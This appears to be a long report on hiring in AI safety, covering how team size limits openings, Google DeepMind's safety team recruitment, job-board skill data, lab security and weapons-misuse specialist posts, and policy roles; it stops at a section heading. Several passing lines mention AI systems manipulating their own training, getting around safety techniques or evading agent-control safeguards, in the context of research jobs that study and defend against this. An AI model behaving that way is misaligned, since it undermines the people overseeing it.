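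Juniors may now ask for less of their senior colleagues' time. In another Anthropic study, one employee said that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often", because they asked Claude first. Senior staff are interrupted less as a result, but juniors have fewer chances to learn how an expert thinks, and the expert has fewer chances to get to know them well enough to write a useful reference.

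### Why small teams have so few openings

These limits affect technical and non-technical applicants alike. Non-technical applicants face a further problem, which comes from the size of the teams.

A hypothetical lab has 30 technical safety staff, 10 governance staff and 2 communicators. Its technical group grows by 21% a year and the other two by 30%, the rates McAleese estimated for the whole field. An assumed 10% of each group leaves every year and is replaced from outside. A group's yearly openings equal its size multiplied by the sum of its growth and departure rates, so the technical group has 30 × (0.21 + 0.10), or 9.3, openings a year.

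| Group | Staff | New posts a year | Replacements a year | Openings a year | Average wait between openings | Chance of no opening in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 30 | 6.3 | 3 | 9.3 | 6 weeks | 1% |
| Governance | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 months | 14% |
| Communications | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 15 months | 67% |

The last column assumes that openings arise randomly and independently. On that assumption, a communicator who looks for work for six months would have a two-in-three chance of seeing no opening at this lab, while an engineer would almost certainly see several.

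The growth rates are the least certain assumption. An established team may grow more slowly than the field, and teams at a lab expanding as fast as Anthropic may grow faster. If the lab froze its headcount, it would hire only to replace people who leave, which would mean three technical openings and one governance opening a year, and one communications opening every five years.

The non-technical teams at this imaginary lab are growing faster than the technical one, but 40% growth in a team of two is less than one new hire. They have few openings because they are small, not because anyone decided to keep non-technical people out.

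Governance applicants may also have fewer options than the table suggests. The four governance openings might call for a lawyer, a specialist in Chinese policy, someone with experience of Congress and an analyst who can read technical papers, so a given applicant may fit only one of them. By contrast, an engineer who narrowly misses one post can try for a similar one six weeks later.

Beginners have even fewer chances. If each group gave a third of its openings to people without experience, the technical group would hire about three beginners a year and governance about one, but communications would hire only one in nearly four years. Even that is probably optimistic, because a beginner in a two-person team has only one colleague to learn from, and the post may be open because someone has just left.

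Small teams also get little practice at hiring. A lab that makes nine technical hires a year can learn which of its tests predict good work and improve them. The communications team may hire so rarely that whoever ran the last search has left before the next one. Such a team may ask trusted colleagues for names, and they are least likely to suggest people from outside the field.

### Too few candidates, posts or mentors?

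Employers often say they cannot find good candidates. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for the field, wrote in spring 2026 that research posts tend to attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research posts often attracted zero to five, even when hundreds applied. They drew on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders, and they were announcing a training programme for non-research roles. lukeprog reported that hiring rounds at Coefficient Giving routinely end with fewer hires than planned.

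In a comment on that post, the blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker, objected that organisations say they desperately need people and then reject thousands of very smart applicants who have put a lot of effort into applying. He had been told that grantmakers needed to be relatively senior, perhaps with six years' experience, and thought that advertisements should say so.

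The two accounts are compatible, because how many applicants count as qualified depends on how much help the employer can give them. Someone who would do well after six months of guidance is a good candidate only for a team with time to provide it. The shortage of candidates that employers describe is therefore probably, in part, a shortage of managers. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Coefficient Giving also failed to fill posts for which it presumably had managers available.

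A shortage of approved posts is harder to see from outside, but MATS found it at some larger organisations. At non-profits, a funder's refusal to pay for a post limits hiring in the same way as a refusal by head office.

My best guess from this evidence is that headcount limits hiring most at the labs and other large employers, while small research groups are short of people who can manage. There may also be a shortage of candidates for senior generalist roles.

 

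Hiring records could show whether a team is limited by candidates, approved posts or managers. If candidates are the limit, approved posts should stay empty for months, and higher pay or a wider search should fill them. If posts are the limit, they should fill quickly, the team should turn away several finalists it would gladly have hired, and hiring should increase soon after the budget does. If managers are the limit, extra money alone should change little, but junior hiring should increase in the months after a new manager arrives.

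The additional £120 million for the UK AI Security Institute could help show what limits its hiring. If staff numbers rise quickly, that would suggest the institute had been short of posts. If its job advertisements stay up longer instead, it is more likely to be short of candidates. If it hires more senior staff and then more juniors, that would suggest it had been short of managers. The test is imperfect because the institute may spend much of the money on compute.

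Researchers could use Epoch AI's daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI to track how long each advertisement stays up and whether junior openings follow senior ones. However, advertisements that are left up permanently would distort the results. Also, only employers know how many positions their teams requested, how many finalists they would have hired with one more position, and how many they turned down because nobody had time to supervise them.

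## Whom does Google DeepMind's safety team hire?

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team hires researchers and engineers. Since about 2024 it has increasingly wanted people who can get known safety methods working in Gemini, Google's main AI model. The team works on technical ways to stop AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster, while other Google DeepMind teams handle governance and policy. The safety team's leader, Rohin Shah, has talked about its hiring often enough to show how its needs have changed.

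### From two teams to one

In May 2022, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) was recruiting for two safety teams. The Alignment Team ran many small projects on how to stop an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment Team had fewer projects and tried to make the most promising methods work on the largest models. Both teams wanted research scientists and research engineers. The Scalable Alignment Team also wanted software engineers, as well as cognitive scientists to run experiments on how people interact with AI systems and judge the systems' output. Neither of these two additional roles required machine learning experience.

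DeepMind treated the differences between these jobs as a matter of degree. It expected scientists to have published more research and software engineers to be better at building large shared codebases, with research engineers somewhere in between. As a rough test for engineers, it said that anyone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours, and shared the teams' interests, would probably be worth interviewing. Engineers did not need a PhD. Scientists could do without one if they had comparable research skill, but DeepMind did not expect to see such candidates.

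By February 2025, the two teams had merged. Google DeepMind invited applications from research scientists and research engineers, and planned to hire mainly engineers at first and a more even mix later in the year. It again accepted scientists without a PhD, and dropped its earlier remark that it did not expect to see any. Candidates did not need to have read hundreds of alignment papers. An interviewer might ask whether an AI assistant that learned how it was being trained would try to manipulate its training. The question has no correct answer, and the interviewer wanted to see how the candidate approached a confusing problem.

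Neither this call nor the 2026 call included a post for cognitive scientists. In 2022, that was the only research post open to people with no background in machine learning.

In both 2022 and 2025, the company warned that it would probably not hold another public hiring round that year. In 2025, it said it would accept applications for only about eleven days, so anyone who missed that round might have had to wait more than a year for the next. It therefore encouraged people to apply even if they could not start for many months.

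Also in early 2025, Google DeepMind recruited for a new applied interpretability subteam, which would use methods for studying the inside of a model to make Google's products safer. One such method is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals and can flag, for example, someone using the model to plan a cyberattack.

The company expected the new hire to spend about half their time on new research and half on implementing existing methods. At first, the only members of the subteam would be the new hire and the subteam's leader. The new hire would have much less freedom than a PhD student and would sometimes do tedious engineering. The company warned that people who strongly valued autonomy and had their own unusual research ideas would probably not like the job. Elsewhere in the team, most researchers could choose their own projects if they persuaded Shah that the work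 mattered and found enough colleagues to join them.

### Why the team needs people who can implement

In an interview on 4 December 2025, Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked Shah which roles were hardest to fill. Shah said the team knew what it needed to do and the harder part was implementing it. Over the previous year or two, it had come to need "people who just want to do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. The team therefore needed more software engineering and less machine-learning research. Research skills still mattered, because someone has to design good tests of whether a safety measure works.

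Implementation is hard because Google has to produce one set of model weights that meets every requirement. Shah guessed that there are about a hundred, including following instructions, behaving safely, speaking many languages and running fast. The requirements interact, so a change to make the model safer can make it worse at something that seems unrelated.

Suppose there are 100 requirements and a safety change has an independent 1% chance of harming each one. The chance that it harms none is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so nearly two out of three such changes would harm at least one. Shah gave no probabilities, and real requirements are not independent, but the example shows why so much of the work is checking for side effects.

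For instance, a researcher may write examples that teach the model to behave better in some respect. Adding them to the later stages of training is fairly easy, but Shah said that the model sometimes then gets worse at something else, and the team can't use the examples. Each attempt takes time, so the company can make only a few safety improvements at once, even if its researchers suggest many more.

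Filters that work outside the model are easier to change because nobody has to alter the weights. However, a check that runs before the user sees an answer makes the product slower. A method that needs access to both the model's internal signals and the surrounding software requires several teams to cooperate.

For example, Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call probes "quite a complex change in production" because they affect so many parts of the system that runs Gemini. Before the company could use such methods, the leader of the applied interpretability subteam and colleagues had to make the model's internal signals available in code that others had heavily optimised for speed. Google DeepMind expected later projects to take much less work as a result. Until the signals were available, another scientist with ideas for better probes would have added little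 to the product's safety.

The team also changed its mind about how much current models matter. It used to avoid working on Gemini's immediate problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar thought current models were probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research that progress on one would carry over to the other. They also wanted to be prepared in case one of the next few Gemini models was such a system. A new subteam, Deep Alignment, therefore works closely with the people who build Gemini.

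The team still does longer-term research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. This is the aim of its work on debate, where AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a judge. But Farquhar and Shah expect a growing share of the team's effort to go into implementation.

### Few openings, too many applications

In the December interview, Shah told Wiblin that Google DeepMind was "hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI at the moment". His team had a couple of roles open, including one for an engineer to test models for dangerous capabilities and write the company's reports on the results. Other teams, including security, were also hiring for work that mattered to AI safety.

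Later that month, Google DeepMind advertised what seems to be the same job, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment* (2025). The two people hired would look for new ways a model could cause a catastrophe and develop ways to measure the risk. Candidates needed extensive research experience, such as a PhD in machine learning.

This doesn't sound much like the software engineer Shah had described less than three weeks earlier. The company told applicants that everyone on the risk assessment team was really a "member of technical staff" who had to be strong in both research and engineering. Shah was probably describing what his whole team needed most, while the risk assessment team still had to invent its methods. Even so, a software engineer encouraged by his description might not have qualified for either of the two posts.

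Shah also said that the team, like many employers, had received a "deluge of AI-assisted applications", and that screening them was so much trouble that the team would be less likely to make open calls in future. He offered to share a form where people could leave their details to be emailed when new roles opened.

The previous year, the team had tried to filter out AI-written applications by adding what Shah called an "LLM captcha" to the application form. This was a question meant to catch language models but not people, though he thought it had also tricked perhaps 5% of the human applicants. The team considered a new version for the latest round, but any question hard enough to catch the newer models would have tricked many more people. Wiblin thought employers might have to charge an application fee, but acknowledged that people would hate that too.

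A mailing list reduces applications by reaching only people who already follow the team. These people are more likely to be serious, but a good engineer who has never heard of the team won't see the job. Fewer open calls would also add to the advantage of candidates whom employers already know.

### The July 2026 round

80,000 Hours released the interview on 2 June 2026, six months after recording it. About seven weeks later, the team opened another public round, with multiple roles across all its research areas. The interview's description of a team with only a couple of openings, and less likely to make open calls, was therefore out of date. Google DeepMind posted the American advertisement on 22 July and again on 14 August, so this round probably stayed open longer than the one in 2025.

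This time Farquhar and Shah described all the roles as "member of technical staff", with some people leaning more towards research and others towards engineering. Everyone had to be able to engineer, and even those who came as researchers had to be fairly skilled at it. Only some roles required an experienced researcher.

Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) set out the minimum qualifications for the role. Earlier in July, the company had again advertised for risk assessment in *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026), which had considerably higher requirements.

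| | Safety and alignment | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Bachelor's degree in computer science or a related software field, or equivalent practical experience | Bachelor's degree in any subject, or equivalent practical experience |
| Minimum experience | Three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research | Five years in deep learning or with large models |
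| Also required | Having worked with research teams | Having run AI experiments in Python, worked on the risks of models in use, and explained technical results to specialists |
| Preferred | Applied safety research; training large models | PhD; publications; safety research; training and running language models |
| US base salary | $174,000–253,000 | $174,000–253,000 |

A software developer who has never trained a model could meet the minimum requirements for the safety and alignment job. They are most likely to lack experience working with a research team, since many programmers at ordinary companies never do this. Practical experience can substitute for a degree, but the company offered no alternative to the required three years of work, which most new graduates won't have.

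In the United States, both jobs also came with shares and a target bonus of 15%. The December advertisement for the risk assessment job had offered a lower base salary, from $136,000 to $245,000. The company may have advertised the job again in July because it had not filled the two posts, or because it had filled them and wanted more people.

The Google DeepMind advertisement gave priority to interpretability and four other areas. Deep alignment involves finding out why a model misbehaves and changing its training. Alignment stress testing includes simulating future risks to see how a model would behave. Researchers in amplified oversight develop ways for people to supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task. People in agent control build safeguards that should hold even if an AI agent working inside Google tries to get around them. As well as doing their own research, new hires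 would put control systems into production and help product teams adopt the research correctly.

Farquhar and Shah were looking for three personal qualities:

- **Mission alignment.** Members of the team believe that AGI might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that they have a responsibility to do something about it. They disagree a good deal about the details and about the best plan.
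- **Agency.** The team wants people who start things themselves, work quickly and can make reasonable decisions when a lot is uncertain.
- **Teamwork.** Members should respect one another and put the team's needs before their own.

Mission alignment is the hardest of these to judge from a CV. Farquhar and Shah wanted applicants who liked their team's approach, so they also described how they thought the team differed from the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. Their team prefers producing evidence to campaigning, and much of its research is about systems far more capable than today's. Farquhar and Shah admitted that this focus had probably made the team late to some useful work on present systems.

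Choosing people who already agree on the mission should save time on arguments about basic aims, and Farquhar and Shah say it lets the team coordinate in ways that others struggle to. But the team may also lose some good candidates at the stage when it knows least about them. For example, a skilled engineer who doubts that AGI is close might do well on a team that installs safety measures in Gemini, and might notice mistakes that people who share the same beliefs overlook.

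### How the team selects people

Applicants first send a CV and, ideally, a short note. Farquhar and Shah suggest one paragraph on why the applicant would fit and another on why they want to join, in "simple blunt language". Bullet points are fine. Farquhar and Shah warn that the staff member who reads the note is "made sad by jargon and empty phrases". The note matters most for people whose past jobs had nothing to do with extreme risks from AI, because they can use it to explain why they want to change direction.

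The team then screens the CVs and notes together. Candidates who pass have a short screening interview about a few things that matter to the team. Farquhar and Shah designed it so that long preparation would not help much, and it has no "leetcode" questions, the programming puzzles that many software job applicants practise.

Fairly few candidates go on to a "remote onsite", which consists of about four video interviews on different topics. In the engineering interviews, candidates may use AI coding agents as much as they like, and Farquhar and Shah expect most people who don't use them to fail. The two care mostly about how productive someone will be with a strong agent, so candidates have to give an agent clear instructions, notice when its code is wrong and decide what to do next.

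The employers MATS interviewed said that experienced people get more out of coding agents than beginners do, so this change may favour experienced candidates. But a beginner who has used agents every day for a year may do better than a veteran who avoids them. Farquhar and Shah do not report which group passes more often.

At the last stage, a very small number of candidates have interviews to match them with a subteam. The process usually takes at least a couple of months, and the team is trying to shorten it. Farquhar and Shah mention no take-home task or paid trial like those METR uses. Without one, staff don't have to set and mark long pieces of work, but the team may never see how a candidate handles a problem over several days.

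### If people are the bottleneck, why were there so few openings?

In February 2025, Shah said people, rather than compute, were the team's biggest bottleneck. Ten months later, the team had only a couple of openings. Both can be true, because adding people could help the team more than adding compute even if Google had approved few hires.

Difficulty absorbing new people might be part of the explanation. Two hires are well below Shah's 25% limit on growth, which would be about seven people for a team of 30, but the team had planned to keep hiring from its February applications throughout 2025, so by December it may already have taken on most of the people it could train.

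Shah's comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI may not show whether their safety teams were growing faster than his. Wiblin was asking about the companies in general, and most of their openings were not for safety work, so Shah may have been comparing whole companies. Even if he meant only the safety teams, he gave no numbers.

Some of Google's safety work has also moved out of the team. In 2024, the team did much of the work on the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models. Shah and Farquhar report that a "huge number of teams across Google" now share this work. Google can therefore employ more people on safety even if Shah's team advertises no jobs.

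The most likely explanation for the position in December is that the team could have used more people than it had posts for. The hiring round in July fits this explanation, since Google may have approved more posts as more of the team's safety measures went into its products. A shortage of suitable candidates doesn't explain the position in December very well, because a team with many approved posts it couldn't fill would probably have had more than a couple of roles open. The team could have been recruiting privately, especially with so many AI-assisted applications, but Shah did not mention any unadvertised posts.

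Google has not said how many posts the team asked for or how many people it hired in any of these rounds. Farquhar and Shah wrote that the company's leadership gives the team significant support, but they were trying to attract applicants at the time. Even with strong support, the team might not get Google's approval for every post it wants.

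## Which skills and technical roles do AI safety job advertisements ask for?

Google DeepMind's safety team mostly looks for people who can do both research and engineering. On the 80,000 Hours job board, the labs as a group advertise even more often for security skills. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the board carried 3,654 AI safety and security postings from 540 organisations. An analysis of all of them found large differences between types of employer.

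### What 3,654 postings asked for

80,000 Hours tags each posting with one or more skills that matter most in the job. A posting for a research engineer might count towards both "research" and "software engineering", so the percentages below can add up to more than 100.

| Skill | All employers (3,654 posts) | Labs (645) | Non-profits (440) | UK AI Security Institute (215) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
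| Research | 43% | 37.1% | 46.6% | 54.4% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 14% | 30% | 39.1% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39.2% | – | 33% |
| Operations | 19.2% | 6.5% | – | – |
| Information security | 18.7% | 48.7% | – | – |
| Strategy | 12.2% | 8.4% | – | – |
| Outreach | 6.9% | – | 21% | – |

For some employers, the analysis gave only the most common skills, so a dash means an unknown share, probably a low one. Its "labs" are Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and all of Google, including teams outside Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours tagged strategy posts as operations until mid-2024, so the 12.2% for strategy covers only postings after 1 June 2024, and the 19.2% for operations is too high. A rough correction puts the operations share at about 15%.

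Labs published 18% of all postings but 46% of those with the information security tag. About 12% of other employers' postings had that tag. Anthropic published 253 of the 645 lab postings, but this doesn't distort the result much, since 45.5% of its postings asked for security skills. The labs had far fewer postings for policy (90), strategy (54) and operations (42) than for security.

The UK AI Security Institute recruits more like a research organisation than a ministry. A third of its posts called for software engineering, compared with fewer than one in eight at other public bodies. About a fifth of its posts combined software engineering with research. Across all employers on the board, nearly half of software engineering posts also had the research tag.

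The analysis includes a separate breakdown of 349 leadership posts, identified by words such as "Chief", "Head" or "Director" in the title. Management was a main skill in 52.4% of them and operations in 35.5%. Only 8.6% had the research tag and 2.9% the software engineering tag.

These figures probably understate how much technical knowledge leaders need. A director may have to understand the research without doing any, and the tags would not show this. The title words above also leave out many people who lead technical teams. For example, Anthropic advertised for an engineering manager to run its cloud security team while staying deeply involved in the technical design, but "engineering manager" contains none of those words.

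### What the postings cannot show

Like other counts of advertisements, this one misses some jobs, especially senior ones, that never reach the board, and some postings may be repeats or lead to several hires. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) first appeared in February 2026 and was still online in late August, so it could have led to several hires. The analysis also included advertisements with no definite job behind them, like Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*. There were probably too few of these to change the percentages much.

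Which jobs the board chooses to list matters more. 80,000 Hours has little reason to list the sales and customer support jobs that make up so much of the labs' hiring, so security's 48.7% share is of the lab jobs that 80,000 Hours considered important for AI safety or security. Its share of everything the labs advertised would be much lower.

The totals also pool three years of postings, so they can't show a trend. Demand for programmers may have changed a lot after AI agents became able to write whole software features, but the totals mix posts from before and after. The figures for strategy imply that about two-thirds of the postings appeared after 1 June 2024, so the later period has more weight. That is roughly 115 postings a month, up from 83 a month before then. Employers may have been hiring more, or 80,000 Hours may have been finding more of their jobs.

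The percentages also don't measure how scarce a skill is. Research is the most common tag, but it is also what most fellowships teach. Someone choosing what to learn would need to know how many qualified people apply for each kind of post, which the board doesn't record.

### Why labs advertise for security so often

The labs' high figure must be partly due to how 80,000 Hours selects jobs. Most definitions of safety work include keeping powerful models from people who would misuse them, so the job board can list a lab's security engineers but leave out the engineers who build its ordinary products.

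But the labs also have an unusual amount to protect. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any of the company's safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, commits it to research on how to prevent such theft. Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* advertisement is for someone to run experiments of about six months each. One uses a mock research environment with extreme isolation and physical security to measure how much this slows researchers down. Another tests whether researchers could do their work without touching the weights directly.

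In one job advertisement, Anthropic asked for candidates who were curious about what it would take to stop attackers with the resources of a state. In another version, it wrote that frontier AI will eventually need security "well beyond where the industry operates today".

Most security work is more routine. The engineer Anthropic advertised for in February might build the systems that issue and replace passwords and keys, or check that nobody has tampered with the software the company uses. Unlike safety research, this work grows with the company, because every new employee, office and cloud supplier adds something to secure.

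Labs may also have to advertise security posts more widely than research posts. Employers already know many safety researchers through fellowships or colleagues, but a good security engineer may have spent ten years at a bank and never thought about AI safety. Anthropic listed experience with classified networks and financial trading systems as useful for its security experiments.

Independent organisations also need security staff, because labs give them confidential information. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* advertisement offered $328,000–579,000, more than the $286,000–503,000 its *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement offered researchers. A non-profit has little reason to pay this much unless good security engineers are hard to hire.

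### Research and implementation at the labs

In interviews in late 2025, MATS Research found that frontier labs treat safety research and implementation as separate jobs. Researchers test new ideas, and implementers put them into products without making the model worse at other things. Rohin Shah described the difficulty of doing this with Gemini.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is a typical research post. One of its sample projects is to train a language model to get around Anthropic's own safety techniques and see how often it succeeds. Another is to run experiments in which AI systems debate each other. Candidates needed significant engineering experience but only some AI research experience, and they did not need published papers.

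OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* is mostly an implementation job, despite its title. The person builds safeguards that detect and stop people using OpenAI's models for serious hacking. The safeguards have to work across the company's products without slowing them down much or intruding too far on users' privacy. OpenAI asked for significant experience of building safeguards against abuse at scale and knowledge of how to train language models. It listed a background in cybersecurity as "nice to have".

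According to MATS Research, labs rely heavily on their existing engineers for implementation. The work usually requires senior software skills that take years in industry to acquire, and nobody outside a lab can practise on its production systems. In the first edition of the MATS study (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues warned that many developers would risk "drowning" in the labs' huge codebases. The safety team can also ask an internal candidate's current manager how good the candidate is.

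As a result, advertisements probably understate how much implementation work the labs do. They are also a poor guide to the competition, because an outsider may be competing with internal candidates who are not included in any count of applicants.

Labs tend to hire internally, but not always. Anthropic has advertised for software engineers to build systems that monitor how customers use its models, and Google DeepMind's public hiring round in July 2026 included implementation work. But OpenAI's requirements would suit someone from a large internet company better than someone who has just finished a safety fellowship. Research jobs are probably more realistic for fellows. MATS Research found that labs would consider fellows for research jobs if they had a specific skill, such as testing language models, or were strongly committed to the mission.

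Some implementation jobs now exist outside the labs. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed an opening for a software engineer to work on Apollo Research's product in London or San Francisco. Engineers who work on Apollo's monitoring tools can learn to make a safety method work for real customers without joining a lab. *Coverage roster*, a tally of vacancies at safety organisations, showed 12 open roles at Apollo on 17 June 2026, six at the UK AI Security Institute and three at METR.

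METR advertises for a mixture of skills. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* runs new models on METR's tests, reads the records closely for errors and explains the results to the public, regulators and the labs. METR required strong software engineering, speed and attention to detail for this role, but a good sense of which research questions matter was optional. For its merged research post, it asked for two to ten years of research experience, according to the job site Hirebase.

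### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

The research tag covers people who do very different work. In its 2024 study, MATS sorted them into Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers.

**Iterators** run quick experiments and use each result to choose the next one. An experienced iterator can predict how an experiment will turn out and knows what to run as soon as computers are free. yams and colleagues gave Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, as the main example.

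**Connectors** link experiments to theory and decide what to study based on their own ideas about how AI could go wrong. They include Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Most can also design and run experiments. Connectors often take a long time to produce anything useful, and employers struggle to recognise good ones in advance.

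**Amplifiers** know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at managing people and projects or explaining the work. They speed up other people's research. Their job title might be research manager or programme lead.

In 2024, lab safety teams most wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, because the founder was usually a Connector pursuing their own idea and had little need for someone with a different one. When yams and colleagues asked one interviewee about hiring another "big ideas" person, the interviewee replied that the field already had many "who don't actually have very good ideas".

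Organisations with 10 to 30 staff prioritise hiring Amplifiers. Founders can manage a handful of people, but with around 20 staff, somebody else has to do it. Several of these employers hoped to find Amplifiers with strong research judgement, but noticed that people with strong judgement tended to be less willing to compromise, so they chose people who could compromise.

The people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about how demand would change. MATS Research found that by late 2025 most technical organisations expected to need Connectors more. John Teichman of MATS added in a reply to a reader that labs still wanted Iterators but were starting to look for people who combined the two types, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste".

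The forecast fits the poor research judgement that Kirgis and colleagues saw in AI agents, but there may still be few jobs for Connectors. If one Connector with a hundred AI agents can do what used to take a team of ten, the organisation may value that person highly and hire nobody else. There would be more jobs if Connectors used the agents to start their own organisations.

Demand for Amplifiers was also rising, especially for people who could manage projects across several organisations or turn technical findings into policy. Ryan Kidd, who worked on both MATS studies, said on the podcast Into AI Safety that training Amplifiers was the "low hanging fruit" of field-building. AI agents may strengthen the case for training them, since somebody has to keep track of far more experiments than before. The job board data don't show whether any of these shifts happened, because the board tags both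 Iterators and Connectors as "research" and may tag Amplifiers as "management", "operations" or both.

### Chemists, biologists and nuclear specialists

The board also has no tag for chemistry, biology or nuclear physics, though labs were looking for specialists in all three in 2026. Their models had become good enough at answering questions in these fields that staff needed expertise to tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one. A request about making a toxic chemical might come from a student or from someone planning an attack, and most programmers could not judge how much the answer would help either of them.

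In March, Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted a manager for its policy on chemical weapons and powerful explosives, and that OpenAI had a similar job. A copy of the advertisement, Anthropic's *Policy Manager*, asked for a PhD in chemistry or a related field and at least five to eight years' experience in defending against these weapons. Candidates also had to know how explosives can spread radioactive material.

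By July, Axios had counted 32 Anthropic openings for people to prevent misuse of its models, from nuclear weapons to financial scams. One was for a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms*, who looks for signs that users want help with nuclear or radiological weapons, investigates suspicious cases and improves the automatic systems that flag them. The job includes being on call and reading disturbing material. Anthropic had similar posts for biology, chemistry and explosives, fraud, and child safety, all with the same pay.

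Anthropic told Axios that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety, many times McAleese's count. The company's figure almost certainly includes people like these analysts, who are not on the research teams he looked for.

Other specialists test the models instead of watching their users. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* leads attempts to get biological or chemical weapons advice out of the company's models. The specialist also runs a scheme that pays outside experts for finding ways to do this, and decides how serious each finding is. OpenAI also advertised a senior post, *Model Policy Manager*, for someone to write the rules for how models should answer questions about dangerous germs and chemicals without obstructing ordinary science.

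Some jobs in biological risk don't require a biologist. A copy of OpenAI's advertisement for a *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* listed as requirements machine-learning engineering, experience of monitoring AI systems and the ability to think like an attacker. This researcher builds tests of what a model can do, and presumably relies on colleagues such as the biosafety specialist to know what to test for.

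The table compares the main jobs in this section whose employers published both requirements and pay. The pay figures exclude the shares that Anthropic and OpenAI also offer.

| Employer and post | Main work | Experience required | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security experiments | Testing new ways to protect models | 7 years in software or security | $405,000–485,000 |
| Anthropic, software security | Building systems that protect weights and data | 8 years in software, with deep security expertise | $405,000–485,000 |
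| Anthropic, alignment science | Safety experiments | "Significant" engineering, some AI research | $350,000–500,000 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity risks | Safeguards against hacking with AI | "Significant" work on safeguards; deep learning | $380,000–500,000 |
| METR, running evaluations | Testing models and reporting results | Strong engineering; no set number of years | $286,000–503,000 |
| OpenAI, biosafety | Leading tests for weapons misuse | 8 years of technical work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | $158,400–320,000 |
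| Anthropic, nuclear harms | Detecting and investigating misuse | Relevant degree or work; experience of enforcing platform rules | $245,000–285,000 |

Weapons and biology specialists generally earn less than engineers, even when employers ask for as much experience. OpenAI's biosafety post started at $158,400 for someone with eight years of experience. A machine-learning researcher working on the same dangers would start at $295,000, according to Axios. The likely reason is that every lab and many other companies compete for people who can train models, while a biodefence expert's other offers may come mainly from universities and government.

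Management roles pay more. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a salary of $375,000–455,000 for the manager of Anthropic's intelligence work on these weapons. Public employers struggle to match even the lower salaries. The UK AI Security Institute's top advertised rate for cyber specialists is far below what Anthropic pays its security engineers, and Axios concluded that people with this expertise were choosing companies over government.

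## What policy and strategy jobs are there, and who gets them?

Labs advertise far fewer policy jobs than security jobs. The policy jobs cover four kinds of work: researching how AI should be governed, writing and applying a lab's own safety rules, dealing with governments, and advising a company's leaders on strategy. Someone well suited to one of these may have little chance of being hired for another.

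It's hard to tell from a job title what a policy job involves. OpenAI's Model Policy Manager writes rules for its models and works in the Safety Systems team, which also deals with mental health and teenagers' safety. Its Safety Policy Manager, Global Affairs works in the department that deals with governments, following new bills around the world and helping to draft OpenAI's public positions. That job pays $171,000–280,000 a year.

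### Governance research and company strategy

Several years ago, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) advertised for research scientists to join its Long-term Strategy and Governance Team. They would map AI's long-term risks and opportunities, and recommend norms and institutions to improve decisions about AI. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience in a relevant field, such as political science, history or philosophy. Technical knowledge of AI was an advantage but not a requirement.

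By September 2024, Google DeepMind was hiring research scientists for a Frontier Safety and Governance Team. It described the team's purpose in almost the same words as before, so this was probably the same group under a new name. The work had become more technical. The team still proposed institutions and forecast what AI would soon be able to do, but now also studied dangerous capabilities in models and helped build the Frontier Safety Framework.

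Allan Dafoe, the director of Frontier Safety and Governance, did not come from machine learning. According to Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, he was a professor at Yale who studied peace between great powers, and later the first director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a former University of Oxford group that is now an independent non-profit.

In spring 2026 Google DeepMind advertised again, this time for a *Researcher, Frontier Strategy & Governance* to write briefings, recommendations and memos for the company's leadership. The researcher can also propose and lead longer projects, but should look for work that will affect executives' decisions. The job therefore combines governance research with company strategy. For example, if the leadership had to decide whether to support an international agreement on testing, the researcher might have a week to explain what each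 government wanted and what the company would have to give up.

A researcher at an independent centre like GovAI doesn't answer to a lab's executives and can criticise a lab without its permission. A researcher inside Google DeepMind can talk directly to the people who make the decisions, but much of what they write will probably never be published.

These jobs also seem to have become more senior. When Google DeepMind advertised in 2024, it mainly wanted early-career and mid-career people. In 2026, it mainly wanted mid-career and senior people and asked for at least five years' experience, though it would still consider beginners. It posted the 2026 job on 23 March and stopped taking applications on 2 April, so people had ten days to apply. Two advertisements aren't enough to establish a trend, but a recent graduate would probably have had a better chance in 2024.

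Some "research scientist" jobs are still outside machine learning. In June 2026, DeepMind was looking for a research scientist in the social sciences to work on what happens after AGI. Shah's technical safety team no longer advertises for cognitive scientists, so people who study human behaviour may now have a better chance with other teams at DeepMind.

### Writing and applying a lab's own rules

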